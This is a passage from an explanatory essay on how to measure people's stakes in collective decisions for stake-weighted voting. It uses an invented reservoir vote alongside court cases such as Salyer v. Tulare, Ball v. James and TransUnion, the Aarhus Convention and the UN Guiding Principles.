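Dev owns his land now, but suppose that in town he would be a tenant of the council, which could make him move again, and that moving again would take away one year of healthy life. Suppose also that he would have eight jobs open to him in town, compared with three in the valley, and that Elif would have five whichever way the vote goes, unless the dam fails.

| Person | Life-plan score | Number of jobs open | Subjection, in years of healthy life |
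|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | Loses 0.9 | Rises from 3 to 8 | Rises from 0 to 1 |
| Ben | Loses 0.8 | Rises from 3 to 4 | Falls from 3 to 0.2 |
| Elif | Loses 0.01 | Stays at 5, with a 1% chance of 0 | Rises from 0 to 2 |

Dev and Ben have nearly everything at stake if we measure effects on life plans, while Elif has hardly anything. If we measure subjection instead, Elif has twice as much at stake as Dev. The choice of measure also determines whether Ben counts as gaining or losing. The reservoir sets back his life plans but increases his independence and the number of jobs available to him.

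The columns can't simply be added together. They have different units, and if Raz is right that all his conditions are necessary for autonomy, a gain in one doesn't make up for a serious loss in another. Eight jobs, for example, don't make up for Dev's loss of the life he had chosen. This is easy to handle when deciding who gets a vote, because a serious loss in any column could be enough, and all three people would qualify. Weighting votes is harder, because it requires deciding how much damage to a life plan is equivalent to a year of subjection.

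Each column also depends on a judgement that doesn't follow from the idea of autonomy, about which plans are central, which options matter, or how bad the threatened losses would be. Life plans come closest to explaining Dev's complaint, but weighing his plan against Ben's still requires an interpersonal comparison.

### If having a say is part of autonomy

Dev might object less to moving than to having his neighbours decide that he must. If so, how much say we give him affects his autonomy, which is supposed to determine how much say he gets.

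Angell and Huseby mention in a note that many people care about taking part in their state's decisions, and that this can be one of their life plans. Excluding such a person from a vote then sets back one of her plans, even if the outcome would not affect her autonomy. Taken literally, this gives anyone who cares enough about taking part a stake in every decision.

Simple algebra shows when this circularity is a problem. Suppose a person's total stake is her direct stake plus *k* times her share of the voting weight, where *k* is what having the entire say would be worth to her. Suppose also that Ben and Carla are the only voters, their direct stakes are 3 and 1, and *k* is 4 for both. Shares of 75% and 25% then add 3 and 1 to their stakes, for totals of 6 and 2. The ratio is still three to one, so counting the value of having a say doesn't change their relative stakes.

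Flora, a retired politician, now takes Carla's place. She has no direct stake in the reservoir but loves voting. Her *k* is 10, and Ben's is 0. If Flora has no say, her stake is 0, which justifies giving her no say. But if she has 70% of the weight, her stake is 7 and Ben's is 3, which justifies giving her 70%. Both allocations are proportional to the stakes they create, so the valley can't use the measure to choose between them.

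As with the interest in recognition, the solution is to leave a person's say out of their stake and secure it with a minimum vote for every resident. Flora has the same say whichever option wins. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would find this hard to accept as a complete answer, because they think a conception of interests should incorporate the values that make democratic outcomes worth respecting. But they can count those values in designing the voting system without counting them again in each person's weight.

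A vote also adds little to a person's control except in the smallest groups. Stilz compares choosing your own dinner with having a large party of friends vote on what you will eat. *Measuring Freedom in Games* (Rommeswinkel 2021) offers a way to quantify the difference, using the mutual information between people's choices and their outcomes, which is how much an observer learns about the outcome from knowing what they chose.

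Suppose Dev is equally likely to want to stay or to go. If he decides alone, his choice completely reveals the outcome, which is 1 bit of information. If he is one of three voters, and each of the other two is equally likely to vote either way, the figure is 0.19 bits. If he is one of 101 voters, it is about 0.005 bits. These figures measure Dev's control over the outcome, but not whether he is subject to someone else's power. A council that always did what he wanted would also give him 1 bit, even though he would depend on its goodwill.

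Beckman (2017), in *Is there a moral right to vote?*, raises a similar doubt about whether one vote serves any important interest of the voter. He answers that democratic institutions can make a significant difference only if some group of citizens votes. This is a reason to value voting rights, but the control belongs mainly to the group. Dev has real power over the reservoir only if enough of his neighbours vote with him.

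### Decisions that belong to one person or body

Some decisions affect other people a great deal without giving them any claim to take part. This is a familiar point about marriage, and Stilz extends it to organisations. Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016. These applicants outnumbered its students and staff, so if everyone affected had an equal vote on admissions, they could have voted themselves in and made it very hard for the university to do its work. She thinks the choice belongs to Harvard, within limits set by justice, such as not rejecting people because of their race, religion or sex.

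Her other examples involve families and political communities. Pensioners have an interest in what a child will earn, but they have no claim to decide whether she learns the piano or computer programming. The Navajo Nation's choice of the language of instruction in its schools affects textbook sellers and English teachers elsewhere, but the decision belongs to the Navajo.

Weighting votes by stakes doesn't solve the problem, because the applicants would still win if each had as much at stake as each member of the university. Brighouse and Fleurbaey derive personal rights from proportionality by saying that these rights protect choices in which only one person has a stake. This explanation works for a person's thoughts, but admissions and marriages affect other people's lives too.

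An autonomy-based measure handles the Harvard case better than an interest-based one. Most rejected applicants can study somewhere else, so they keep an adequate range of options, and few have built their lives around one university. But the disappointment of those few doesn't entitle them to a vote either. Stilz concludes that we need an independent account of which decisions belong to whom, and that this account largely settles who should take part.

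Some theorists think everyone affected should draw up that account, perhaps through a global democracy that then leaves many decisions to smaller groups. Stilz replies that such a body would lose its authority if it ignored basic rights to self-determination. She imagines that the United States had annexed its zone of occupied Germany in 1945 after a joint referendum in which American voters outnumbered German ones. Weighting votes by stakes might have defeated the annexation, since the Germans had far more to lose, but the result would still have depended on how many Americans voted. Stilz objects that the Germans should not have been outvoted by people with whom they had never agreed to form a state.

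On her view, people govern themselves when they share a commitment to a political enterprise and accept how it makes decisions, even if they lose some votes. If Dev regards the valley as his community and accepts how it makes decisions, being outvoted needn't make him less autonomous. But if he belongs to an Indigenous people whom the valley absorbed against their will, even a heavily weighted vote may be the wrong remedy, and his people may have a claim to decide about their own land.

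That claim has limits, because Stilz does not allow self-governing groups to significantly harm others or threaten their essential rights. If Carla and her neighbours could get safe water from wells, Dev's people might be entitled to refuse the reservoir however much the others wanted it. If the reservoir were the only source, they might have to accept it, or at least negotiate. Some measure of stakes is therefore needed even here, because whose decision this is depends on how badly others need the water.

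## Should stakes be measured before the outcome is known or after?

Ben will certainly lose his farm if the valley builds the reservoir, so it makes little difference when anyone measures his stake. Elif has a 1% chance of losing 40 years of life, and nobody will know whether she loses them until long after the vote. Her stake is 0.4 years if measured before the outcome is known (ex ante), and either 40 years or zero if measured afterwards (ex post).

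The table gives the residents' stakes in years of healthy life, with each person's share of the total in brackets. It assumes that a failure of the dam would not change anyone else's figure.

| Person | Ex ante | Ex post, if the dam holds | Ex post, if the dam fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.2 (4%) | 0.2 (5%) | 0.2 (0.5%) |
| Ben | 3 (65%) | 3 (71%) | 3 (7%) |
| Carla | 1 (22%) | 1 (24%) | 1 (2%) |
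| Dev | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Elif | 0.4 (9%) | 0 | 40 (90%) |
| Total | 4.6 | 4.2 | 44.2 |

The reservoir loses a stake-weighted vote in every column, because Ben has more at stake than Carla. But suppose three of Carla's neighbours would each gain as much as she does. The reservoir then passes by 4 to 3.6 with ex ante weights. If the residents knew the dam would hold, it would pass by 4 to 3.2, and if they knew it would fail, they would reject it by 43.2 to 4. The ex ante margin is the average of the other two, weighted by probability. The valley has a 99% chance of gaining 0.8 years overall and a 1% chance of losing 39.2 years, for an expected gain of 0.4 years.

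### Who is affected before anyone has decided?

In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), Goodin argues that a principle based on actual effects is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are.

Suppose the valley will get a dam at one of two sites. A northern dam would flood only the northern farms, and a southern dam only the southern ones. If only the northerners vote, they will choose the southern site and flood the farms of people who had no vote. If only the southerners vote, the reverse will happen. If everyone votes, half of the electorate will turn out to be unaffected. No electorate would consist of exactly the people its decision affects. Lagerspetz (2015) explains the argument in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* with a similar case, where one option would change only A's situation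 and the other only B's. In a passage that Angell quotes, Goodin concludes that nobody could tell who is entitled to vote "until after the very decision has been decided".

David Owen replies in *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) that we only need to know that a decision will affect someone, and this can be clear before we know how. The northerners have their farms at stake whichever site is chosen. Arrhenius responds similarly to the political theorist David Miller in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*. Suppose group X would gain 10 units and group Y would lose 10 under one policy, while under another X would gain 5 and Y would stay as it is. Miller would say that only the first policy affects Y. Arrhenius points out that Y has 10 units at stake in the choice between them, whichever policy is chosen.

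The circularity therefore comes from using the status quo as the baseline. If we instead compare the options on the ballot with each other, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem requires, nobody's stake depends on which one wins.

Listing the options settles the uncertainty about the vote, but not about whether the dam will hold. If it will hold, Elif's life will go the same way whether or not the valley builds it, so she in fact has nothing at stake. If it will fail, she has everything at stake.

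Angell's reply, which covers this case too, is that the all-affected principle is an ideal for judging ways of making decisions, not a set of instructions for drawing up a list of voters. We may have to accept some uncertainty about whether the right people took part, and sometimes we will find out only afterwards. He adds that Goodin also presents his own principle as an ideal.

Defining the ideal by what actually happens makes the principle coherent, but it makes a person's rightful say depend too much on luck. Suppose two valleys have identical dams, residents and votes, and fifty years later one dam fails and the other doesn't. On this view, Elif should have had most of the say in one valley and none in the other, although the residents of both did the same things for the same reasons. It is more plausible that she should have had the same say in both.

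Sweden built a nuclear plant at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen. Arrhenius notes that the whole city lay within 40 kilometres of the plant, and that the Danes would arguably have borne most of the burden of a serious accident. Yet they had hardly any democratic influence over the choice of site, the maintenance rules or the decision to close the plant. No such accident happened, but it would be odd to conclude that the Danes had no stake in the reactors' safety.

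### Actual, probable or possible effects

Angell and Huseby leave open whether a decision must actually affect someone to give her a say, or whether a probable or possible effect is enough. Goodin takes the most inclusive view and would give a vote to everyone whose interests any possible decision might affect, under any possible agenda.

The reference to agendas matters because people can have a stake in which options are listed. Suppose the council's ballot offers a reservoir or no reservoir, and omits a pipeline that would bring water to Gita in the next valley. She has nothing at stake in whether the reservoir is built, but a lot at stake in whether the pipeline is listed. If only people with a stake in the listed options may vote, the council can exclude her by leaving out the pipeline.

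However, the list of omitted options is endless. Lagerspetz explains that any dollar or hour that goes to one purpose could have gone to another, so everyone in the world has a potential interest in every decision. Goodin accepts this and concludes that, ideally, nearly everyone alive would have a vote on nearly every decision, wherever it is made. Angell argues that limiting the principle to important interests wouldn't help much, because any decision could affect anyone's central life plans, given a long enough causal chain and enough imagined circumstances.

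Lagerspetz objects that Goodin's version defeats the purpose of the all-affected principle. People turned to the principle because they hoped it would show where to draw the boundaries between electorates, and Goodin's version implies that ideally there would be none. Since a worldwide vote on everything is impossible, we still need boundaries, and the principle no longer helps us draw them. Nor can we just get as close to the ideal as possible, because we need to know what counts as closer. For example, if the whole world can't vote on the reservoir, it doesn't follow that the nation should decide instead of the valley.

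Goodin thinks that including too many people does no harm, because unaffected people would vote at random, their votes would cancel out, and the affected people would decide. Lagerspetz replies that if a million unaffected people voted alongside a thousand affected ones, in real life the million would often vote on trivial or mistaken interests, or on old prejudices.

The argument fails even if they do vote at random, because their votes don't cancel exactly. When a million people toss coins, one side typically leads by about a thousand votes. If the thousand affected people all agreed, they would still lose about 16% of the time. If they split 600 to 400, the majority among them would lose about 42% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

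Two proposals fall between counting actual effects and counting possible ones. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, would include everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that the state has the legal authority and capacity to take. In the valley, this rule would include Elif, because engineers can foresee that dams sometimes fail. It would include Gita only if the council had the legal authority and the money to build the pipeline. A national government can do much more than a valley council, so its electorate might still be very large.

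Arrhenius would include only people with something at stake in the choice actually being made. Alternatively, he would adjust each person's influence to take probabilities into account, so that most people would have little or no influence over most decisions. For example, someone with a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 40 years of life has an expected loss of about one second. Her weight would be so close to zero that there is no need to exclude her from the electorate.

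Tiny weights can still add up. If eight billion people each faced that chance, their combined stake would be 320 years, far more than the valley's 4.6. That is the right result if the risk is real, because we should then expect eight deaths. But an invented probability, multiplied by enough people, could also outweigh the stakes of everyone in the valley. The method therefore depends on good estimates, and people may disagree about those.

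Weighting by probability also gives Lagerspetz a way to measure how close an electorate is to the ideal. An electorate is closer if the valley loses less expected welfare because of who votes and how much each vote counts. Azrieli uses the same approach to calculate the welfare lost by giving everyone an equal vote. People who value the principle for equal respect or autonomy, rather than for its results, would need another measure.

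### Two ways to average a stake

A person's stake may vary in direction as well as size. D is the change in her welfare if the valley builds the reservoir instead of rejecting it. E is the probability-weighted average over the possible outcomes, and vertical bars denote absolute value.

Her stake could then be |E(D)|, the size of the expected change, or E(|D|), the expected size of the change. Possible gains and losses cancel in the first formula but not in the second, which takes the size of the change in each outcome before averaging. Elif's stake is 0.4 under both, because the dam can only harm her or leave her as she is. The formulas differ only for people who might either gain or lose.

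Suppose a project would give Hugo a 55% chance of gaining 10 years and a 45% chance of losing 10, while Ingrid would lose 2 for certain. Hugo's expected change is 5.5 − 4.5 = +1, so he votes for the project, and Ingrid votes against it. If votes are weighted by |E(D)|, his vote has weight 1 and hers has weight 2, so the project fails. This agrees with the expected total change of 1 − 2 = −1. If votes are weighted by E(|D|), the weights are 10 and 2, so the project passes although it is expected to do more harm than good.

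When a gain counts the same whoever receives it, Brighouse and Fleurbaey's proof still works if we replace the level of each person's interests with its expected level. Votes weighted by |E(D)| therefore select the option with the higher expected total, provided everyone votes for their own expected interest and uses the same probabilities as the officials who set the weights.

However, a voter's weight should also depend on what he knows when he votes. As far as the officials in the earlier example can tell, Dev is equally likely to gain or lose two years by moving. If he knows which it will be, his vote reveals it, and he should have a weight of 2, the expected size of the change. If he knows no more than the officials do, his vote tells them nothing about how the move will turn out, and he should have a weight of zero. In general, officials should consider the different changes a voter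 might expect when she votes, and average their sizes according to how likely each expectation is. Hugo would deserve a weight of 10 if he could find out before the vote how the project would affect him.

This suggests a better use for E(|D|). If Hugo alone had to decide now, he would approve the project and expect to gain 1 year. If he could learn the result first, he would approve the project only in the 55% of cases where he gains 10, for an expected gain of 5.5 years. Learning the result is therefore worth 4.5 years to him. This is half the difference between E(|D|) and |E(D)|, and the same formula holds for any prospect. People for whom this difference is large have a strong claim to a study, a trial period or a delay before the vote, though they may not need heavier votes.

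The expected size of the change is also a reasonable measure for deciding whom to admit. The project will either add ten years of healthy life for Hugo or take ten away, so it would be strange to say that it barely affects him. A threshold based on E(|D|) would admit him, and weighting votes by |E(D)| would then prevent his large but nearly balanced risk from overruling Ingrid's certain loss.

But E(|D|) requires more information, because it depends on how the outcomes of the two options are paired. Suppose a woman by the river has a 1% chance of drowning in a flood if the valley's voters reject the reservoir, and a 1% chance of drowning in a dam failure if they approve it. Either death would take 40 years from her life, so |E(D)| is zero. If the same storm would kill her with or without the dam, E(|D|) is zero too. If different storms would kill her, the vote decides whether she drowns in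 up to 2% of possible futures, and E(|D|) is about 0.8 years. To choose between these figures, officials need to know how dangerous each option is and how each storm would affect her with and without the dam.

### When losses to the worse off count for more

Prioritarian weighting complicates averaging. Brighouse and Fleurbaey state their theorem for options with known effects, so it doesn't specify whether to apply the function f before or after averaging over risks. Ex ante prioritarians average a person's possible welfare levels, then apply f. Ex post prioritarians apply f to her welfare in each outcome, then average the results.

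Suppose the valley must choose how to resettle Ben. It can lease him a new farm, which has an even chance of succeeding or failing. His welfare level would be 100 if the farm succeeds and 0 if it fails. Alternatively, it can find him a secure job that would give him a level of 36. Let f be the square root function.

| | Risky farm | Secure job | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante: average, then take the root | √50 = 7.07 | √36 = 6 | Farm |
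| Ex post: take the root, then average | (√100 + √0)/2 = 5 | √36 = 6 | Job |

The order changes the size and direction of Ben's stake, which is 1.07 towards the farm ex ante and 1 towards the job ex post. Ben would vote for the farm because his expected welfare is 50 there and 36 in the job. If his vote had the ex post weight of 1, that weight would count towards the farm, even though it measures a stake in the job. For example, if the only other voter preferred the job with a weight of 0.5, the farm would win by 1 to 0.5, although the job is better by 1.5 on the ex post view.

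Sometimes no weighting of votes can produce the result that ex post prioritarians favor. Suppose a hundred villagers each have a welfare level of 40. A project would raise this to 40.5 for 99 of them and kill the other, reducing that person's level to zero. Nobody knows who it will be. Each villager's expected level rises from 40 to 40.095, so they all vote for the project, and it passes however the valley weights their votes. Ex post prioritarians would reject it, because the sum of the square roots of the welfare levels falls from 632.5 to 630.0.

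Someone who wants to weight votes by stakes therefore has a practical reason to prefer the ex ante version, because it never conflicts with a unanimous vote based on people's own prospects. Supporters of the ex post version would also have to explain for whose sake the valley would overrule Ben if he alone bears the risk of the new farm and taking that risk is in his interest.

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond gave another reason to care about prospects, in a criticism of Harsanyi's utilitarianism. Suppose the valley has one farm to lease, and Ben and a neighbour have equal claims to it. Whoever gets it will have a welfare level of 100, and the other will have 0. The council could give it to the neighbour or toss a coin. Ex post, the sum of the square roots is 10 either way, so the two methods rank equally. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gave both people a chance. Ex ante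 prioritarians agree, since each person has an expected level of 50 before the toss, and the square roots of those levels add up to 14.1.

But the ex ante calculation creates a problem once the coin has landed. If the neighbour wins, Ben's prospects are again 0 and the neighbour's are 100. A second toss would raise the sum from 10 to 14.1, so by this calculation the council should toss again. The same reasoning applies after every toss, so the council would never hand over the farm.

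Broome argues in *Fairness* (1990) that people's claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength, and that when people have equal claims to something indivisible, giving them equal chances partly satisfies each claim. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), he treats unfairness as something bad that happens to a person, and therefore as part of the outcome. On this view, losing the farm after a fair toss is a different outcome from losing it without ever having had a chance. An ex post measure can count that difference, and the council has no reason to toss again, because Ben has had his chance. But anyone using the measure must then decide how bad it is to be denied a chance.

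Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve argue against the ex ante view in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (2013). They say that if you know you would prefer the same option whatever you learned, you should choose it now. Suppose the council can give Ben and his neighbour a secure level of 36 each, or toss a coin so that one gets 100 and the other 0. The coin looks better ex ante, because the square roots of their expected levels add up to 14.1, compared with 12 for the secure option. But whoever wins, the square roots of their actual levels will add up to 10, so a prioritarian who knew the winner would choose the secure option. The council already knows this, so not knowing who will win seems a poor reason to toss the coin.

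The argument also applies to the hundred villagers. The sum is 630.0 whoever dies, so learning the victim's name would always lead a prioritarian to reject the project. A defender of the ex ante view can reply that the villagers' ignorance does matter, because it lets the council justify the project to each of them by pointing to her improved prospects. If the council knew the name, it could not say this to the person who was going to die.

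The scope of the argument depends on how the risks are related. If Ben and his neighbour each had a separate coin, both would win in a quarter of cases, for a sum of 20, which is better than the secure 12. Someone with full information would sometimes prefer the gamble, so the principle would not apply. Ex post prioritarians would still reject the gamble, because its expected sum remains 10, but they would need a further argument. The case against relying on prospects is strongest when a group is certain that someone will lose badly but doesn't know who.

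### Is bearing a risk a loss in itself?

Suppose Elif lives below the dam for 40 years and it never fails. On a purely ex post measure, the dam did her no harm. In *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein distinguishes the harm of being exposed to a risk from the harm that may result from it, and thinks people have an interest in avoiding both. On Finkelstein's view, Elif was worse off for living below the dam even though it held.

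John Oberdiek, in *Towards a Right Against Risking* (2009), explains the loss in terms of autonomy. He compares imposing a risk on someone to laying a trap where she might walk. Even if she never steps on it or learns it is there, she can no longer walk that way safely, so she has fewer safe options. Oberdiek builds on Raz's view that autonomy requires an adequate range of options. Likewise, Elif can't live safely in her own home once the dam is above it.

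Critics doubt that a probability can make anyone's life worse. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry argues in *Risk, Harm, and Responsibility* (1995) that risk is not itself a form of harm. One difficulty is what the 1% means. If it only reflects what engineers don't know, then a dam that was always going to hold was never a threat to Elif, and better instruments could have removed the supposed harm without changing anything in her life. If it is the rate at which similar dams fail, it depends on which dams count as similar. The rate might be 1% among all dams but 0.2% among dams on granite.

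The comparison with a trap has a similar weakness. We can say which path a trap blocks whether or not anyone steps on it. If the dam holds, it is less clear which option Elif lost, because staying at home turned out to be safe. Oberdiek could answer that an option isn't safe for her if she can rely on it only by luck.

Adding a separate harm of risk could also count the same danger twice. Elif's stake of 0.4 years already reflects the chance that she will die. If we count exposure to the risk as a further harm and value it at 0.4 years, her expected loss, her stake becomes 0.8 years. People in the valley would need a reason to think that the exposure is bad for her apart from what it might lead to. If Finkelstein's harm of risk is just another description of Elif's worse prospects, it gives no reason to increase her weight.

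Some losses from risk are undisputed. Elif may sleep badly, pay more for insurance or find that nobody will buy her house. These losses happen even if the dam holds, so any welfare measure can include them. Suppose the worry and expense are as bad for her as losing half a year when the dam holds, and her loss if it fails is still 40 years. Her expected loss then rises from 0.4 to about 0.9 years, and her share of the total from 9% to about 18%. The effects of living with the danger can add more to her stake than the danger itself, but a calm neighbour with the same risk then has less at stake.

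### Votes beforehand, compensation afterwards

The valley can measure stakes at different times for different purposes. It must allot votes before it knows whether the dam will hold, so their weights can depend only on prospects. If the dam fails and Elif dies, her death alone won't show that 9% was too little, but it would have been too little if the officials had ignored evidence of a higher risk.

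The valley's residents can also vote again when they learn more. Suppose an inspection after ten years raises the estimated chance of a fatal failure to 5%. Elif now has 30 years to live, so she has 1.5 years at stake in a vote on whether to drain the reservoir. Ben's loss of his farm no longer counts if draining the reservoir wouldn't bring the farm back. Dividing a decision into stages lets each person's influence change with their risk, but only while the residents can still change the decision.

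Compensation can be set after the outcome is known. The council can promise to make up any loss once Dev has moved, instead of guessing whether he will end up two years better or worse off. It will still have to estimate how his life would have gone if he had stayed, but it won't have to predict how he will adapt to town.

A promise of this kind changes stakes before the vote. It raises Dev's expected change from zero to a gain of one year, because he now has an even chance of gaining two years or breaking even. That gives him a reason to support the reservoir. If he thinks the council has an even chance of keeping the promise, his expected gain falls to half a year. The option on the ballot therefore includes the terms of compensation and the likelihood that anyone will pay it.

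If the council waits to see whether the dam fails, Elif may die before it can compensate her. Money could still help her family, but not her, and after an extinction there would be nobody left to pay. To compensate her personally, the council has to pay her while she is alive for the worse prospect, whether or not the dam later fails. It can do this without deciding whether risk is a harm. It could also spend the money on a stronger dam, which would protect her better than a promise from a council that might be bankrupt after the flood.

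## How have institutions measured stakes?

The valley's figures are invented, but some real water districts in the American West give people more votes if they own more land. Courts, environmental authorities and companies also have to decide who is affected enough to be heard, or whose losses to deal with first.

### One vote per $100 of land

The Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District in California covers 193,000 acres of farmland. When the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed its voting rules in *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Water District* (1973), 77 people lived there, 18 of them children, and four companies farmed about 85% of the land. The district stored and distributed water for farming and charged landowners for its projects according to how much their land benefited. Only landowners could elect its directors. Each landowner had one vote for every $100 of assessed land value, or part of $100,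 whether or not they lived in the district. Companies could vote too, and the largest, J.G. Boswell, had 37,825 votes.

A group of landowners and residents sued, claiming that these rules denied them equal protection of the laws. The Court had already required equal votes in elections for bodies with general powers, such as counties, but had left open a possible exception for special-purpose bodies that affect some people much more than others. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for six of the nine justices, held that the district fell under this exception.

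His main evidence for weighting votes by land value was a project that cost about $2.5 million. The district charged landowners $13.26 an acre, so Boswell owed $817,685 for its 61,666 acres. Three small owners with less than four acres between them owed $46 in total and had one vote each. Boswell paid about $21.62 per vote, and the small owners paid about $15.33. If a landowner's stake is her bill, votes followed stakes closely, with a slight advantage for the smallest owners. However, because the district charged for this project by the acre but gave votes by land value, someone with poor land would have paid as much per acre as Boswell and had fewer votes per acre.

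Assessed value is a proxy for a welfare-based measure in dollars, and election boards could read it from existing lists. California used it to grade landowners' stakes to the nearest $100, but gave no weight to anyone without land. The Court accepted that the district's activities might affect residents, but said the same argument would apply to shoppers in distant cities, who also pay for irrigation through the price of food. Grading everyone's stakes avoids that problem by giving a shopper a tiny weight and someone whose house might flood a large one.

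Tenant farmers had no vote either, though the Court conceded that their interests resembled landowners' in many ways. It worried that large landowners could create votes by giving short leases to loyal employees. It also suggested that a tenant could bargain for his landlord's vote when negotiating the lease. That would be little help to Ben because his landlord can evict him.

### The flood of 1969

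In a dissent joined by two other justices, Justice William O. Douglas described what had happened to people without votes. Four rivers flow into the Tulare Lake Basin. In 1952, storing water from one of them in nearby Buena Vista Lake had protected the basin from flooding. During the 1969 flood, the district's board voted 6–4 to table a motion to divert water there again. According to Douglas, Boswell dominated the board and had a long-term farm lease in the Buena Vista basin, where the water would have interfered with the next season's crops. The flood covered 88,000 acres of the district. At its crest, the water was 15½ feet above the home of a resident named Ellison, one of the plaintiffs.

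The majority opinion doesn't discuss the board's vote, and treats flood control as incidental to storing water. If Douglas's account is right, the rule failed in two ways. It gave no weight to Ellison's home and job, which an interest-based measure would have counted. It also gave Boswell votes for its land in the district, and Boswell's side could use those votes to protect a lease outside the district. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem requires a voter's weight to reflect everything she stands to gain or lose from the choice. Suppose the flood would cost Boswell $10 million on its land in the district, and diverting the water would cost it $12 million on its lease. Boswell would vote against the diversion, with a net stake of $2 million. If its vote were weighted by the damage to its land, it would count for $10 million against the diversion, even though that damage is a reason to divert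 the water.

Boswell owned about a third of the land, but Douglas wrote that it had enough votes to elect a majority of the board. The district had held no election since 1947. State law protected small landowners from expensive projects by requiring approval from a majority of the landowners voting as well as a majority of the votes. The 190 smallest owners, who had 2.34% of the land, could therefore block a project together. But the board could decide whether to divert floodwater without their approval.

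Douglas also objected to companies voting at all. A company has no well-being of its own, so its stake can only represent the stakes of people such as its owners and workers. Boswell's employees might have had more to lose from the flood than from a poor harvest at Buena Vista, but the company's votes didn't represent their interests separately from those of its shareholders.

### When the stakes change but the votes don't

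Eight years later, in *Ball v. James* (1981), the Court extended the exception to a much larger district. The Salt River district in Arizona delivered water to the owners of 236,000 acres and included large parts of Phoenix and almost half the state's population. Only landowners could vote for its directors, mostly in proportion to their acreage.

This rule dated from 1903, when local farmers formed an association to repay the federal government for irrigation works. By 1980, 98% of the district's operating income came from selling electricity to about 240,000 customers, and about 40% of its water went to uses other than farming. Landowners' property still secured $290 million of bonds, but electricity revenue had covered all the payments, and the association had last charged its members an assessment in 1951. Acreage therefore measured a risk that had cost landowners nothing for decades.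 An ex ante measure should weight that risk by the chance that electricity revenue would fall short.

The Court upheld the rule by five votes to four. Justice Potter Stewart asked whether the district affected landowners disproportionately more than the people seeking a vote, and concluded that it did. He saw people who bought electricity from the district as simply customers of a business. Justice Byron White dissented, arguing that these customers were subsidising the landowners' water and that no state regulator controlled the district's electricity rates. White and Justice Harry Blackmun, who joined his dissent, had been in the majority in *Salyer*, so they accepted the exception but objected to extending it.

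The figures in White's opinion allow a rough estimate of the stakes. In 1974, the district's water operations cost about $14 million more than they earned, and electricity revenue made up the difference. Divided evenly, that subsidy was worth about $59 per acre and cost each of the district's 1980 customers about $58. Someone with 100 acres would gain about $5,900 and pay $58. A homeowner with a quarter of an acre would pay about $43 more than she gained, and a tenant in Phoenix would pay $58 and gain nothing from the subsidy. A large landowner had much more at stake than any one customer, as the Court's test requires. But customers as a group paid as much as landowners received, and customers without land had no vote.

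White pointed out a middle option between equal votes and excluding everyone without land. The district could have let all residents vote and given landowners greater influence. Justice Lewis Powell, who agreed with the majority, preferred to leave such changes to the state legislature, which Arizonans elect with equal votes. The legislature had already changed the rules in 1976 so that landowners elected four of the fourteen directors with one vote each, whatever their acreage. That change helped small homeowners, but tenants in Phoenix still had no vote.

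### Affected enough to be heard

Some institutions only check whether a person's stake passes a threshold. To have standing to sue in a US federal court, a plaintiff must show that the defendant's conduct has caused her a concrete injury or is about to, and that a ruling in her favour would probably put it right. She supplies the evidence, and a judge decides whether it is enough. This resembles an interest-based measure because the judge asks whether one of her interests has been set back, and doesn't subtract her gains elsewhere. Dev could cite the loss of his land as an injury even if compensation left him as well off as before.

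The test depends more on how definite an injury is than on how large it is. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), two members of a conservation group said that American-funded projects abroad threatened animals they hoped to see again someday. The Supreme Court held that they needed definite plans to return. Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed with the result but admitted that requiring them to buy airline tickets might seem trivial. Tickets would have made their claim easier to check but would hardly have changed how much they stood to lose.

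Whether a risk counts as an injury can depend on what the plaintiff wants from the court. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals. The Court let the 1,853 people whose reports the bureau had sent to other companies seek damages, but not the other 6,332, whose files had stayed with the bureau. It added that a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can be enough for someone who wants a court order to prevent the harm. Under this approach, Elif might be able to sue to have the dam made safer, if a judge thought a 1% risk was large enough, but not to get compensation merely for having lived below it.

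The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental decisions whose members are mostly in Europe and Central Asia, has a broader test. It defines the "public concerned" as people whom a decision affects or is likely to affect, or who have an interest in it. Environmental organisations qualify automatically if they meet the requirements of national law. For projects on the treaty's list, which includes large reservoirs, authorities must inform the public concerned early, let people comment and take the comments into account. This is again closest to an interest-based measure, and officials decide whom to notify. People who pass the test have a right to be heard but no share of the decision. Countries may set a stricter test for challenging a decision in court, such as a "sufficient interest" or the impairment of a right.

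The test can include people who face a small risk of a disaster. In 2017, the convention's compliance committee found that Britain had not given people in Germany a reasonable chance to learn about the planned Hinkley Point C nuclear plant and take part in the decision. It said authorities should consider how far the effects of an accident could reach, even if an accident is very unlikely. By that standard, the people of Copenhagen should have had a say about the Swedish reactors across the water.

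National requirements can still exclude people who have a stake in a decision. Sweden allowed environmental organisations to appeal against planning decisions only if they had at least 2,000 members, a threshold that only two met. The European Court of Justice rejected this rule in 2009, in a case about a tunnel for power cables in Stockholm. It noted that the rule could exclude local associations, which are often the ones concerned with smaller projects. Membership is easy to count, but it doesn't measure how much an organisation's members stand to lose.

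### Ranking harms by severity

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, a company that can't address all its harmful effects on human rights at once should start with the most severe. Severity depends on scale, scope and whether the harm can be remedied. A UN guide to the principles explains scale as how grave the harm is and scope as how many people it affects. A harm is harder to remedy the less a company can do to restore people to a situation at least as good as the one they were in before.

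This is close to an interest-based measure that counts only losses. Human rights protect some of people's most important interests, and under the principles, a company's good works don't offset its failure to respect rights elsewhere. A company hired to build the valley's dam couldn't offset Dev's loss of his land by improving the local clinic. The guide also treats severity as more important than probability. Elif's possible death might therefore take priority over the loss of Ben's farm, even though her expected loss is 0.4 years and his is 3.

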